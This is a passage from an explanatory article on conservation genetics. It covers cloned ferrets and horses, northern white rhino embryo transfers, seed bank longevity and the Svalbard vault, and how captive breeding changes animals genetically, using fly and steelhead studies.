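The black-footed ferret is the clearest success so far. In 1979, biologists thought this North American predator was extinct, but in 1981 a ranch dog near Meeteetse, Wyoming, came home with one in its mouth. Conservationists eventually took 18 ferrets into captivity, and seven of them bred. Those seven founders have produced well over 11,000 kits, and vonHoldt and colleagues put the current population at roughly 650, including captive animals.

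Willa, a female black-footed ferret, died in 1988 and left no surviving descendants, but a sample of her cells went to San Diego. Scientists put her DNA into eggs from domestic ferrets, a related species, and domestic ferrets carried the clones. The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born on 10 December 2020. She never bred, because her womb had not developed properly. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service did not blame cloning for this, since other black-footed ferrets have the same condition.

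Noreen and Antonia, two more clones of Willa, were born in 2023. Antonia mated with a male called Urchin and had three kits in 2024, two of which survived, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024). The Service's *A New Generation Begins* reports four more litters in the summer of 2025, with six female and six male kits. Their parents include Noreen, Antonia and the two surviving kits from 2024. By that count, 15 descendants of Willa's clones had been born. Elizabeth Ann and Noreen have since died.

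Willa is now the eighth founder. An eighth unrelated founder raises a population's starting gene diversity only from about 93% to 94% of the wild level, by the formula used for the antelope herd in the first section. Willa adds more than that today, because the other seven lines have been losing variation for decades and hers has not. A co-founder of Revive & Restore, the non-profit that led the cloning, said in WKNO's *Clones of endangered ferrets offer path to recovery, scientists say* (2026) that Willa had three times more genetic diversity than the closely related ferrets in the programme.

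One kit is not enough to carry all of this into the population. If Willa had a single copy of a rare gene variant, each kit of a clone has an even chance of inheriting it. The chance that neither of Antonia's surviving kits from 2024 inherited it is one in four, and each further kit of a clone halves the chance that none of them did. If a variant is lost, scientists can clone Willa again for as long as her cells last. They cannot do the same for most of the other ferrets from Meeteetse that left no descendants. According to vonHoldt and colleagues, the only other ferret with a stored cell line is a male.

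A clone of Willa also differs from her in its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food. Mitochondria have a small set of their own genes, which mammals inherit from the mother through the egg. Willa's clones grew from domestic ferret eggs, so they have domestic ferret mitochondria. Only females pass mitochondria on, so if a clone's son mates with an ordinary black-footed ferret, the kits inherit some of Willa's genes from him and black-footed ferret mitochondria from their mother. Breeders can therefore remove the domestic mitochondria by continuing the line through males, but they lose some of Willa's genes each time they leave a female out.

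The clones also lack anything Willa learned in the wild, and her genes give no known protection against sylvatic plague, the disease that has repeatedly wiped out ferret colonies. In Colorado Public Radio's *Endangered cloned ferret gives birth, in a first for conservation* (2024), Ben Novak of Revive & Restore says he hopes eventually to edit ferrets' genes to make them resistant. For now the clones and their kits are too valuable to release, and only later generations are meant to go back to the wild.

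Przewalski's horse, the wild horse of the Central Asian steppe, was cloned slightly earlier. The first clone, Kurt, was born in August 2020 from cells frozen 40 years before, and a second, Ollie, followed in 2023. Both are male, so they will not pass the mitochondria from their domestic egg donors on to the herd. Neither was old enough to breed when Novak and colleagues reviewed the field in March 2025.

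### Thirty-nine rhino embryos and no calf

The last two northern white rhinos, Najin and her daughter Fatu, live under guard at Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya. Sudan, the last male, died in 2018. Neither female can carry a calf. According to The Standard's *The Last Two*, Najin's hind legs, deformed partly by years on a concrete floor in a Czech zoo, could not bear the extra weight of a pregnancy, and Fatu has a problem with her uterus. Najin retired from egg collection in 2021, but Fatu's ovaries still supply usable eggs.

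BioRescue, an international group of scientists and conservationists, began collecting the eggs in Kenya in 2019. A laboratory in Cremona, Italy, fertilises them with thawed sperm from dead males. By August 2025 the group had collected eggs from Fatu 21 times and made 38 embryos (Safari Park Dvůr Králové, *BioRescue scientists produced three new embryos*, 2025). Another collection in early 2026 brought the total to 39 embryos.

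The embryos need southern white rhinos as surrogate mothers. The team first practised with southern white embryos, and one of these led to the first rhino pregnancy from an embryo transfer, in a female called Curra in September 2023. She died of a bacterial infection two months later, after heavy rain flooded her enclosure. Leibniz-IZW's *World’s first successful embryo transfer in rhinos* describes the 70-day foetus as well developed and attributes Curra's death to the infection, not the procedure.

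The team first transferred a northern white embryo in July 2024. By April 2026 it had made six transfers, and none had led to a lasting pregnancy, according to Ol Pejeta Conservancy's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026). After the second, in December 2024, the surrogate's uterus showed changes, but tests did not confirm northern white DNA. Two new surrogates have joined the programme, but reports from later in 2026 still describe 39 embryos and no calf.

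Six failed transfers are weak evidence against the method. BioRescue had made 13 transfers in rhinos when it announced Curra's pregnancy, the only one it had confirmed. If northern white embryos had the same one-in-thirteen chance, all six transfers would fail about 62% of the time. But at that rate, 39 separate transfers would produce only about three pregnancies, and some of those might end early. In early 2024 the project's leader, Thomas Hildebrandt, thought a calf could arrive in two to three years. Because a white rhino pregnancy lasts about 16 months, it would need to start by about late 2025 for a calf to be born by early 2027.

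Even several calves would have little genetic diversity, because Fatu has been the only source of eggs since 2021. The freezers also hold living cells from 12 northern white rhinos, which could add diversity if laboratories in Osaka and Berlin can turn them into working eggs. Those eggs, like Fatu's, would still depend on a successful embryo transfer to produce a calf.

### Eggs, wombs, elders and prairie dogs

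All four routes need things that no frozen zoo can store. Cloning needs fresh eggs, usually from a related species that is still common. In mammals, cloning across species has worked only when the two lineages separated less than 6.5 million years ago, so a mammal with no close living relative may have no suitable egg donor, however good its frozen cells are. Cloning is less restricted in fish and amphibians, which do not need a womb. Some have produced fertile clones from the eggs of species that separated from theirs tens of millions of years ago.

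A cloned mammal embryo needs a surrogate mother that matches it closely enough in hormones, length of pregnancy and size at birth. When Chinese researchers put giant panda DNA into rabbit eggs and used a cat as the surrogate, an embryo developed for about ten days and then failed.

Many young animals also need elders to learn from. A rhino specialist outside BioRescue told National Geographic that rhinos learn their behaviour rather than inherit it. Hildebrandt therefore wants a calf to spend years with Najin and Fatu, although its genes could last much longer in nitrogen. Najin is in her late thirties, and white rhinos live to about 40. The two females grew up in a zoo, and in 2018 their keepers introduced a southern white female, Tauwo, to teach them how wild rhinos behave. If Najin and Fatu die first, a calf could grow up among southern white rhinos, but it would learn their habits.

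The last requirement is somewhere to live. Black-footed ferrets eat prairie dogs and shelter in their burrows, so plague and drought harm them through their prey as well as directly. Wyoming returned ferrets to Meeteetse in 2016. *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse* (Koshmrl, 2026) reports that plague had cut them to one confirmed animal by 2020. Wildlife managers released more, including 18 in 2022, but plague struck again a year later. In August 2026 surveyors searched the area for a couple of hundred hours and found none. Ferrets have done better in Wyoming's Shirley Basin, where conservationists first released them, but *Black-footed ferrets aren't thriving anywhere* (Koshmrl, 2026) treats this as a rare and relative success. More genetic variety may help ferrets in the long run, but they will still need prairie dogs.

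### Cheap insurance, or permission to let go

The argument for banking cells anyway is that a vial takes up very little space, and nobody can collect a sample from a line that has already died out. Willa's cells were frozen in 1988, eight years before scientists first cloned a mammal from an adult's cells. Sampling while a species is still common also captures more of its genetic variation.

Frozen material can also make living collections cheaper. Novak and colleagues cite a model for the Oregon spotted frog in which breeders fertilise every generation with frozen sperm from the founders. To keep 90% of the founders' genetic variation for a century, the programme would need 58 breeding frogs instead of 1,826 and cost $21 million instead of $537 million. These figures are projections, and the programme would still need living frogs and people to look after them.

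In June 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and Colossal, the company behind the edited wolves, were planning to bank DNA from the country's protected species. Phelan's article on the plan, *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (2026), reports that the list of protected species has grown much faster than its funding. According to vonHoldt and colleagues, most endangered species in the United States receive less than $1,000 a year for recovery.

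The objection to frozen zoos is that officials who believe a laboratory can restore a species later may find it easier to approve a mine in its habitat or cut its protection. Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, gave grounds for this worry in April 2025, when he welcomed Colossal's wolves as a sign that innovation could do more for endangered species than regulation.

People who run these programmes reply that banking supplements habitat protection. The Fish and Wildlife Service says cloning is "not a replacement" for protecting habitat, and vonHoldt and colleagues, some of whom work for Colossal, agree. A survey in the Czech Republic, Germany and Italy also found broad public support for assisted reproduction in conservation when it accompanies established methods such as habitat protection. But the objection is about what governments will do with the technology, so scientists' intentions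 and public preferences do not fully answer it.

Frozen cells are worth much less without habitat, so having them is not a reason to give habitat up. Refusing to freeze cells would not protect the habitat. Farmers had ploughed up much of the ferrets' prairie, and disease had spread through what was left, long before anyone froze Willa's cells. Without those cells, the ferrets would have the same damaged prairie and only seven founders.

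## Stored seeds: how long they last and what they leave out

Seeds in a freezer at −20 °C still age, though very slowly. Reactive forms of oxygen damage a seed's membranes, proteins and DNA, and a dry seed cannot repair the damage until it takes up water. If there is too much to repair by then, it never sprouts. Drying slows the damage because the reactions depend on molecules moving, and as water leaves, the fluid inside the cells thickens and eventually sets like glass. Cooling stiffens it further and slows the remaining reactions. Drying also makes freezing safe, because a dry seed has too little free water to form harmful ice.

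According to an old rule of thumb, a seed's storage life doubles with every percentage point of moisture it loses and with every 5 °C of cooling. The rule works only for moderately dry seeds above freezing, so it cannot be used to predict how long seeds will last in a vault.

### The viability equation

Seeds in the same jar die at different times. In 1980 Richard Ellis and Eric Roberts, seed scientists at the University of Reading, published an equation for the share still alive after a given time in constant conditions:

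v = Ki − p/σ

- v is viability, the share of seeds still alive, on the probit scale. A probit counts standard deviations along a bell curve, so 0 means 50% alive, 1 means 84% and 2 means 98%.
- Ki is the viability of the batch when storage begins, also in probits. It depends on how ripe the seeds were and how people handled them before storage.
- p is the time in storage.
- σ is the standard deviation of the seeds' lifespans, in the same units as p. It is also the time in which viability falls by one probit. It varies with the species, and it grows as the store gets drier and colder.

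The equation assumes that the lifespans follow a bell curve. Take a batch with Ki = 2 and σ = 50 years:

| Years in storage | v in probits | Seeds alive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 98% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 50 | 1 | 84% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 150 | −1 | 16% |

In a colder store that doubled σ to 100 years, half the seeds would be dead after 200 years. Careless handling before storage can lose much of that gain. If the same batch arrived with only 84% of its seeds alive (Ki = 1), half would be dead after 50 years in the original store and after 100 in the colder one.

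A few seeds last far longer than any bank would plan for. Researchers in Israel grew a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old from a Roman-era site. But a bank needs most of the seeds in a batch to survive, and the equation describes survival across the whole batch.

### Testing and regrowing

A seed bank cannot tell by looking which seeds are dead, so it has to germinate a sample from time to time. Early losses are hard to detect. In the example, viability falls by less than five percentage points in 25 years, while a test on 50 seeds can easily be off by seven. Every test also uses up seeds. *Mind the gap* (Dhanjal-Adams, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes the Millennium Seed Bank's target of 1,050 seeds for a collection that can support restoration. Of these, 500 are for re-establishing a lost population, 100 for working out how to germinate the species and 50 for a first test,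 which leaves 400 for monitoring and research.

Many banks fall well short of this. The Millennium Seed Bank's network holds 2,507 collections of critically endangered plants, and it has germination tests for only 15% of them. About three-quarters of the tested collections germinated at rates above 75%, but nobody knows whether the untested ones would do as well.

When viability drops too far, the bank has to sow some of the seeds, raise the plants and store a fresh harvest. The FAO's standards for genebanks call for this once viability falls below 85% of its starting value, which takes about 52 years in the worked example. Waiting longer is risky because dead seeds cannot contribute to the next generation.

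Each regrowing changes the collection, partly through selection. Seeds that aged quickly in storage leave no offspring, and the plants best suited to the bank's soil, day length and harvest date produce the most seed. *A Critical Review of the Current Global Ex Situ Conservation System* warns that a sample from another country can lose genetic variation this way, or fail entirely. Wild relatives of crops are especially difficult to regrow. Many yield few seeds and drop them as soon as they ripen, and many need pollen from another plant, so pollen from a neighbouring plot can contaminate them.

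The second is genetic drift, the same chance loss of variants that erodes captive herds. By the formula in the first section, a regrowing with an effective population size of 25 loses 2% of the remaining gene diversity, and ten regrowings lose about 18%. That loss would take five centuries with one regrowing every 50 years, but only one century in a warm, damp store that forced a regrowing every ten years. Good storage therefore protects genetic variation largely by making regrowing rare. Regrowing is also expensive, and many genebanks have long backlogs of samples that need it.

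### Seeds that die when they dry

Some seeds cannot survive the drying that a conventional bank requires. Botanists call these seeds "recalcitrant" and seeds that tolerate drying "orthodox". Recalcitrant seeds leave the parent plant moist and already active. Many belong to tall trees of tropical rainforests, where a seedling that starts quickly can grow into a gap in the canopy before its rivals. Oaks also have recalcitrant seeds, and an acorn puts down a root in autumn and sends up leaves in spring.

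In 2018 Sarah Wyse, John Dickie and Kathy Willis estimated that 36% of critically endangered plant species have seeds that cannot survive drying, Mongabay reports. They combined test results with a model that predicts a seed's response to drying from the plant's relatives, habitat and traits. Very few medicinal plants or wild relatives of crops had such seeds. Seed banking therefore works well for crops but much less well for rainforest trees, many of which are among the most threatened plants.

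Dhanjal-Adams and colleagues later produced a lower estimate for 6,120 critically endangered plants that the Millennium Seed Bank's network had not yet banked. On a cautious count, about 12% need another method of storage and 64% could not be classified. When the researchers added less certain predictions, the figures became 17% and 13%. The unclassified plants account for much of the apparent gap with the 2018 estimate. Among the classified plants, 32% need another method on the cautious count and 20% on the looser one. The list of critically endangered plants has also more than doubled since 2018, so the two studies cover different sets of species.

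The usual alternative is to cut the embryo out of the seed and freeze it in liquid nitrogen. This takes as little space as a seed bank but costs more and often requires new research for each species. Wyse told Mongabay that for tropical rainforests it may be "naïve and dangerous" to count on ex situ collections, and that protecting the forest may be the only workable method.

### From Aleppo to Svalbard and back

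The Svalbard Global Seed Vault is a backup for other genebanks. Norway opened it in 2008 inside a mountain on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. Depositors pay nothing and can withdraw their seeds whenever they want. In June 2026 the vault held 1,401,285 samples, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that 21 genebanks delivered more than 16,000 more in October. That should bring the total to about 1.417 million, if nobody withdrew any in between.

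The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) made the first withdrawal from the Svalbard vault. Its genebank near Aleppo, Syria, had the largest collection of crop diversity from the Fertile Crescent, where farming began. ICARDA (2019) reports that it sent 116,476 samples, about 80% of the collection, to the vault between 2008 and 2014. The civil war forced the last staff to leave the site in 2014.

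In September 2015 ICARDA took back 38,073 samples in 128 boxes from Svalbard. Crop Trust's *Sowing the Seeds for Tomorrow* reports that cultivated wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas went to Morocco, while faba beans, forage plants and wild relatives of cereals and pulses went to Lebanon. Staff sowed the seeds that November and harvested new seed from many of them in 2016, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017). ICARDA returned more than 20,000 fresh samples to Svalbard in 2017. It withdrew the rest of its deposit in 2017 and 2019, and by October 2019 it had returned 71,229 samples.

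This is the clearest case of a seed archive doing what its founders intended. It was an easy test of the seeds, none of which had been in the vault for more than about 11 years, but a harder test of the people and institutions around the vault. ICARDA still had experienced curators who could move from Aleppo to Lebanon. Governments provided facilities and money, and a treaty on crop genetic resources gave countries agreed rules for sharing seeds. The new sites also gave ICARDA farmland close to where the wild relatives grow.

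Staff had to irrigate the crops, then thresh, dry and pack the seeds and test them for disease and viability. They managed about 30,000 samples a year, but even at that rate, rebuilding the whole collection might take until 2030 or later, according to Nature Middle East (2020). Genebanks without a second copy cannot rebuild this way. In 2011 a flood in Thailand's national genebank destroyed some of its 20,000 unique rice samples, according to *Genebanks at Risk*.

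### Crops that stop evolving

A stored variety keeps the traits it had when it was collected, while pests, weather and the farmer's choice of seed keep changing the same variety in the field every season. Critics of seed banks argue that after a few decades the stored version may no longer suit the place it came from, and that the best way to conserve a crop is to keep farmers growing it.

Comparisons of old and new samples support the first part of this argument. In *Selection for Earlier Flowering Crop Associated with Climatic Variations in the Sahel*, Yves Vigouroux and colleagues (2011) grew pearl millet collected across Niger in 1976 alongside millet collected there in 2003. The region had suffered repeated droughts between the two collections. The later millet matured sooner, and a gene variant linked to early flowering had become more common than chance would explain. Eviatar Nevo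 and colleagues (2012) found that wild wheat and barley grown from seeds collected in Israel in 2008 flowered more than a week earlier than plants grown from seeds collected there in 1980.

The same studies also show why stored seed is useful. Without samples from 1976 and 1980, nobody could have measured the change. As the millet adapted, it also became smaller, with smaller spikes, so a breeder who wanted the larger spikes might have to go back to the old seed. A variety can also disappear from fields altogether when farmers switch to commercial seed or war drives them off their land.

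In an interview for *How the Svalbard seed vault could help protect Africa's food future* (2026), Ronald Kato put the objection to Lene Krøl Andersen, who heads the Nordic genebank that runs the vault. She compared the vault to a library from which breeders can take the traits they need for future crops. That is a good answer if the aim is to feed people, because a drought-tolerance gene from an old barley is useful in a new one even if the old barley could no longer grow in its home village.

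Seed storage works less well for the variety itself and for the people who bred it. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Celebration Meets Urgency at Latest Seed Vault Opening in Svalbard* (2025) describes new deposits from Peru and the Philippines as crops that embody generations of farmers' knowledge and culture. The seeds do carry the effects of farmers' past choices in their genes, but they contain no instructions for when to sow them, how to store the harvest or what to cook with it. A genebank can record some of this, but farmers learn much of it by doing the work.

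Most conservationists therefore treat the two methods as complements. Farms keep a crop evolving and its growers skilled, while a bank protects variants that the farms may lose. Quechua farmers in Peru's Potato Park grow their traditional potatoes and send seed from them to Svalbard. If the farmers stopped growing them, the vault could later supply seed to others, but those people would have to learn how to grow it.

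### Returning extinct plants to the wild

Wild plants are harder to restore than crops because they have to survive without a farmer. Abeli, Dalrymple and colleagues (2019), in *Ex situ collections and their potential for the restoration of extinct plants*, searched the literature and surveyed conservation biologists for attempts to restore plants that had disappeared from the wild, either everywhere or in one area. They found 13 attempts, of which three succeeded, five partly succeeded, four failed, and one was too recent to judge. Failures are less likely to be published, so the true success rate may be lower.

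Most of the attempts used living plants from botanic gardens. Only two used material from seed banks, and although both worked, two cases are too few to show that banked seed does better. Of 67,620 samples of native plants in European seed banks, conservationists had used only 64 to restore or move wild populations.

Pressed plants in museum collections are a much poorer source. Researchers in Belgium tried to germinate 2,672 seeds from old specimens of 26 plants that had disappeared from the country. Eight seeds sprouted, all from one species, and none grew into a healthy seedling.

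Even healthy seeds may not be enough if they all descend from one plant, as the toromiro's do, or if nobody knows where the species grew, as with the *Brugmansia* shrubs. Like the defenders of frozen zoos, Abeli and colleagues warn that a collection is no substitute for protecting wild populations.

*Bromus bromoideus*, the Belgian grass that growers revived from forgotten seeds, shows how much a plant can depend on what people farm. It used to grow among spelt, an old kind of wheat that few farmers in western Europe still plant. Six collections now keep the grass alive. When researchers asked local farmers about reintroducing it, most were against it.

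## Genetic change in captive populations

A living herd or flock has to keep breeding, unlike dry seeds, which can be stored until conditions improve. Its genetic makeup changes with each generation, even if the number of animals stays the same. Geneticists distinguish four kinds of change.

- Drift is the chance loss of gene variants from one generation to the next.
- Inbreeding depression is the fall in survival and fertility when relatives breed. Most animals carry some harmful variants that do little damage in a single copy. Relatives tend to carry the same ones, so their young are more likely to inherit two copies.
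- Relaxed selection is the loss of pressures that weed out harmful variants in the wild. Keepers provide food, vets treat disease and fences stop predators, so animals that would have died young survive and breed. Harmful variants, including new mutations, can then build up.
- Adaptation to captivity is natural selection for life in a cage, aviary or hatchery. Variants that help an animal breed there become more common, even if they would harm it outside.

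It can be hard to tell relaxed selection from adaptation to captivity. *Minimizing genetic adaptation in captive breeding programs* (Williams and Hoffman, 2009) cites a study of the Mallorcan midwife toad, which develops defences in response to predators. After nine to twelve generations in captivity, the toads' defences developed more slowly and were weaker. The defences may have decayed because nothing was hunting the toads, or captivity may have favoured toads that put less energy into them.

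The geneticist Richard Frankham has done much of the experimental work on adaptation to captivity. In *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs* (2007), he links drift, inbreeding and the build-up of mutations to small populations, and argues that standard zoo management already addresses all three. Adaptation to captivity, by contrast, tends to go faster in large populations.

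### Drift and the 90% target

Since drift removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of a population's gene diversity in each generation, the share left after t generations is

(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

If the Socorro dove's effective population size had been 50 throughout its roughly 37 generations in aviaries, the species would have kept 0.99^37, or about 69%, of the genetic diversity it arrived with. With an effective size of 500, it would have kept 0.999^37, or 96%. Both sizes are only illustrations.

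The same formula also gives the level of inbreeding. In a closed population that mates at random, the share of diversity lost equals the average chance that an animal's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestral copy. At an Ne of 50, that chance would be 31% for today's doves, compared with 25% for the offspring of a brother and sister whose parents were unrelated.

Zoos commonly aim to keep 90% of the wild population's gene diversity for 100 years. The 90% figure is a judgement about how much loss a population can tolerate, not a biological threshold. The 100-year period comes from a guess about how long species would need zoos. Frankham cites a 1986 paper's prediction that many species would spend 100 to 200 years in captivity, until the human population shrank and left them somewhere to live.

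Because the target covers a fixed number of years, it is much harder to meet for animals that breed young. A population with 20 unrelated founders starts with 97.5% of wild diversity. To stay above 90% for a century, it needs an Ne of only about 25 if generations last 25 years, about 63 if they last ten years, and about 230 if they last 2.7 years, as in the Socorro dove. At the typical ratio of Ne to head count in captive populations, an Ne of 230 requires almost 900 birds. A population with only five founders starts at 90%, so any further loss would take it below the target.

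The gap between Ne and head count can be much wider. *Rapid loss of genetic variation in large captive populations* estimates that laboratory populations of about 5,000 fruit flies each had an Ne of only 185 to 253, or 4% to 5% of the head count.

### Breeding the animals with the fewest relatives

The main defence against drift is to breed the animals whose genes are rarest in the population. Coordinators identify them by using the studbook to calculate each animal's mean kinship, which is its average kinship with every living member of the population, including itself. The kinship of two animals is the chance that two copies of a gene, one drawn at random from each animal, come from the same ancestral copy. It is 0 for unrelated animals, 1/4 for full siblings and 1/2 for an animal compared with itself, if its parents were unrelated.

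Suppose a herd of 20 includes a female with no relatives and a male with nine full siblings. Her mean kinship is 0.5/20, or 0.025. His is (0.5 + 9 × 0.25)/20, or about 0.14. If she dies without young, the herd may lose her variants, whereas the male's siblings carry most of his, so the coordinator gives her priority for breeding. The population's gene diversity equals 1 minus the average of the animals' mean kinships, so favouring animals with low values preserves as much diversity as possible.

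Many programmes also pair animals with similar mean kinships, according to Sauve, Hudecki and colleagues in *Improving species conservation plans under IUCN's One Plan Approach*. If a female with rare genetic variants mated with a male whose variants were common, their offspring would carry both, and breeders could no longer increase the rare variants without also increasing the common ones. Coordinators also avoid pairing close relatives, which limits inbreeding.

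This kind of management seems to help. *Expected demographic and genetic declines not found*, an analysis of more than 400 zoo and aquarium populations over nearly 20 years, found no change in the genetic and demographic characteristics of most of them, although small, closed populations are expected to decline. But 20 years is less than one generation for some of the longest-lived animals, and the analysis did not test whether the animals could still live in the wild.

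### What sets the speed of adaptation

Frankham predicts adaptation to captivity with a version of the equation that livestock breeders use to forecast the results of selection:

GA = S × h² × Σ (1 − 1/(2Ne))^(i−1), summed over generations i = 1 to t

- GA is the total genetic change in reproductive fitness, meaning an animal's success in leaving offspring, after t generations in captivity.
- S is the strength of selection. It measures how far the animals that breed differ from the average of the whole population.
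- h² is heritability, the share of the variation between animals that comes from genes they can pass on. Selection has no lasting effect on differences that come only from diet or luck.
- Ne and t have their usual meanings. The bracket allows for the variation that drift removes, which leaves selection less to work with.

The change in the first generation is S × h². Over the dove's 37 generations, the total change is 17 times that amount at an Ne of 10, 31 times at 50 and 36 times at 500. A larger population adapts further because it keeps more of the genetic variation that selection acts on. But at the larger sizes, the number of generations matters much more than Ne, so halving the time in captivity at an Ne of 500 would almost halve the change.

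Frankham argues that most genetic adaptation to captivity comes from variants that were rare in the wild because they were harmful there. One enzyme variant in captive olive fruit flies rose in frequency from 1% to about 40%. Another spread among captive screwworm flies and made them worse at flying, which would be a serious defect in the wild but matters less in a rearing cage.

When selection spreads a variant, neighbouring DNA spreads with it and displaces the alternatives. Selection can therefore reduce diversity even at sites in the genome that don't affect fitness in captivity. *Widespread selective sweeps affecting microsatellites in Drosophila populations adapting to captivity* found that diversity at eight such sites in 23 fly populations fell 12% faster than expected from drift alone. The retention formula therefore somewhat overestimates how much diversity a captive population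 keeps.

The changes can be large. After 25 generations in captivity, a population of wild rats began breeding much earlier, stayed fertile more than twice as long and had almost three times as many litters. The share of sterile females fell from 35% to zero, and the rats became more docile and better mothers.

### Fruit flies in easy and hard conditions

Rare animals are unsuitable for experiments that need dozens of populations and generations, so Frankham's group used the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In *Modeling problems in conservation genetics using captive Drosophila populations*, Frankham and Loebel (1992) compared flies kept in the laboratory for a year with flies newly caught where the captive flies had come from. The captive flies' competitive success in the laboratory had doubled in about eight generations.

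Gilligan and Frankham (2003), in *Dynamics of genetic adaptation to captivity*, followed large populations of flies for up to 87 generations. By then, fitness in captivity was 3.33 times its starting value. Half of the gain came within 15 generations and three-quarters within 31. Frankham's equation predicts a steadier rise in large populations. Selection probably slowed as the flies became adapted to the laboratory, and selection also removes genetic variation, whereas the equation assumes that only drift does. If zoo animals follow the same curve, the early generations of captive breeding are the most important to avoid.

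These two experiments measured only success in captivity. *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations* (Woodworth, Montgomery and colleagues, 2002) also tested flies in conditions meant to imitate the wild. The researchers first kept 23 populations in easy conditions for 50 generations, with effective sizes from 25 to 500. Fitness in those conditions fell in the small populations because of inbreeding and rose in some of the large ones because of adaptation. The researchers then moved flies from every population to the harsher, wild-like conditions, where each population's reproductive fitness was 64% to 86% below that of control flies.

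The largest and smallest populations did worst. Inbreeding had damaged the small ones most, and the large ones had adapted most closely to captivity. Keeping a population as large as possible therefore does not guarantee that its members can return to the wild.

The figures should not be applied directly to rhinos or parrots. In the group's related experiments, "wild" meant a crowded laboratory culture in which flies had to compete. Real habitats have predators, parasites and weather, and mammals and birds can learn. Fifty generations take a few years in flies but would take more than a millennium in elephants.

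### Steelhead after one generation in a hatchery

Steelhead, the sea-going form of rainbow trout, provide the best evidence from a real release programme. Hatcheries raise young steelhead, release them to migrate to sea, and can count their offspring by DNA testing when the adults return to spawn.

Hatchery fish may breed poorly in the wild because of their genes or because they grew up in a hatchery. Hitoshi Araki and colleagues (2007) separated these effects on the Hood River in Oregon by comparing two groups of fish that were bred and raised together in a hatchery. One group had two wild parents, and the other had one wild parent and one first-generation hatchery parent. When both groups later spawned in the river, the fish with a hatchery parent produced only 55% to 60% as many offspring as the others, according to *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the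 wild*. Because both groups grew up in the same place, the difference probably came from their parents' genes.

In 2012 Mark Christie and colleagues tested the other half of Frankham's account, improvement in captivity. They found that first-generation hatchery fish from the Hood River had nearly twice the lifetime reproductive success of wild fish when both bred in the hatchery, but 15% less when they bred in the river. Christie, Yin and colleagues (2026) recount both results in *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding* and add an experiment with fish from another Oregon river, the Siletz. They crossed hatchery and wild fish in every combination, raised the young in identical conditions and measured gene activity in 120 of them. Activity differed in 385 genes between young with two hatchery parents and young with two wild parents. Many of these genes affect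 growth, immunity, metabolism or behaviour.

A mother's condition can affect her young, so the team also compared fish with a hatchery mother and a wild father to fish with a wild mother and a hatchery father, and found that only five genes differed. Selection in the hatchery is therefore the most likely cause of the 385 differences, though the team could not rule out inherited chemical marks that change gene activity without changing the DNA sequence.

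The damage can persist after fish return to the river. Araki, Cooper and Blouin studied the next generation of steelhead on the Hood River in *Carry-over effect of captive breeding reduces reproductive fitness of wild-born descendants* (2009). Wild-born fish with two hatchery-reared parents had 37% of the reproductive success of those with two wild parents, according to Scientific American's *Watering Down the Fishery Gene Pool*.

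A similar experiment on the Wenatchee River in Washington State supports the Hood River result. *Broodstock History Strongly Influences Natural Spawning Success in Hatchery Steelhead* reports that hatchery females with two wild parents reproduced about as well in the river as wild females, while those with one hatchery parent did only about half as well. But a hatchery programme for Chinook salmon had much milder effects. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness* analysed 13 years of data on 7,481 fish and found a significant difference in reproductive success only among males. For some individual years, there was only enough data to detect a difference of 50% or more.

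Salmon and trout may also adapt unusually fast because, as Christie and colleagues note, they have large populations, genetic variation and enormous numbers of eggs. A zoo tiger has a few cubs, most of which keepers try to save, so selection has less to act on in each generation.

### Thirty-one managed populations

The evidence from zoo animals is more recent and less direct. *Contemporary genetic adaptation in zoos and conservation breeding programs*, a preprint, uses records from the Species360 database on 31 managed vertebrate populations, including the scimitar-horned oryx. Drew Sauve of African Lion Safari, a Canadian wildlife park, led the work. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in reproductive success was heritable. The more of this heritable variation a population has, the faster selection can raise its average fitness.

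They found adaptive genetic change in many of the populations, at rates similar to those in the wild. The change could still be harmful, because captive animals are adapting to captivity rather than to the wild. Reproductive success is also an odd measure in a managed programme, where how many young an animal has depends partly on whether a coordinator recommends it for breeding.

The study shows that fitness in captivity can evolve in ordinary breeding programmes as well as in laboratory flies and hatcheries. It did not test whether the change harms animals after release. African Lion Safari's *Evolution in Zoos and Conservation Breeding Programs* describes that question, and which traits are changing, as subjects for further research.

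Kinship management did not prevent such change in the houbara bustard, a desert bird that several countries breed for release. Sauve and colleagues cite a programme in which body mass, courtship display and the production of eggs and sperm evolved within five generations, although managers used mean kinship to choose pairs.

Frankham cites three reviews in which releases of captive-bred animals succeeded less often than relocations of wild animals (38% against 75%, 50% against 71% and 13% against 31%). These results are consistent with genetic harm but cannot prove it, because captive-bred animals may also fail for lack of experience in finding food or avoiding predators.

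### Slowing adaptation, and what it costs

Williams and Hoffman reviewed 90 articles and concluded that the best remedy is to keep animals in captivity for fewer generations. The simplest way is to release them soon, but that works only if the original threat has gone. Otherwise, keepers can delay breeding by separating the sexes or using contraception. Delayed breeding also slows drift, because fewer generations pass in a century.

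Delaying breeding can leave a population unable to breed. Female elephants and white rhinos that go too long without having young can develop reproductive tract disorders, and some primates need early social and sexual experience to breed normally later. Small cats age too quickly for long delays. Contraception studies covered 55 captive mammal species but had shown that fertility returned in only 19. Widespread delays would also worsen the ageing that Meireles and colleagues found in zoo populations.

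Frozen sperm avoids some of these problems. If breeders fertilise each generation with sperm from the founders, half of every newborn's genes come straight from animals that never adapted to captivity. Frozen sperm can also replace costly and risky transfers of animals between zoos. But Frankham notes that reliable methods do not exist for most endangered species and are expensive to develop, and that the sperm needs to be collected early in a programme.

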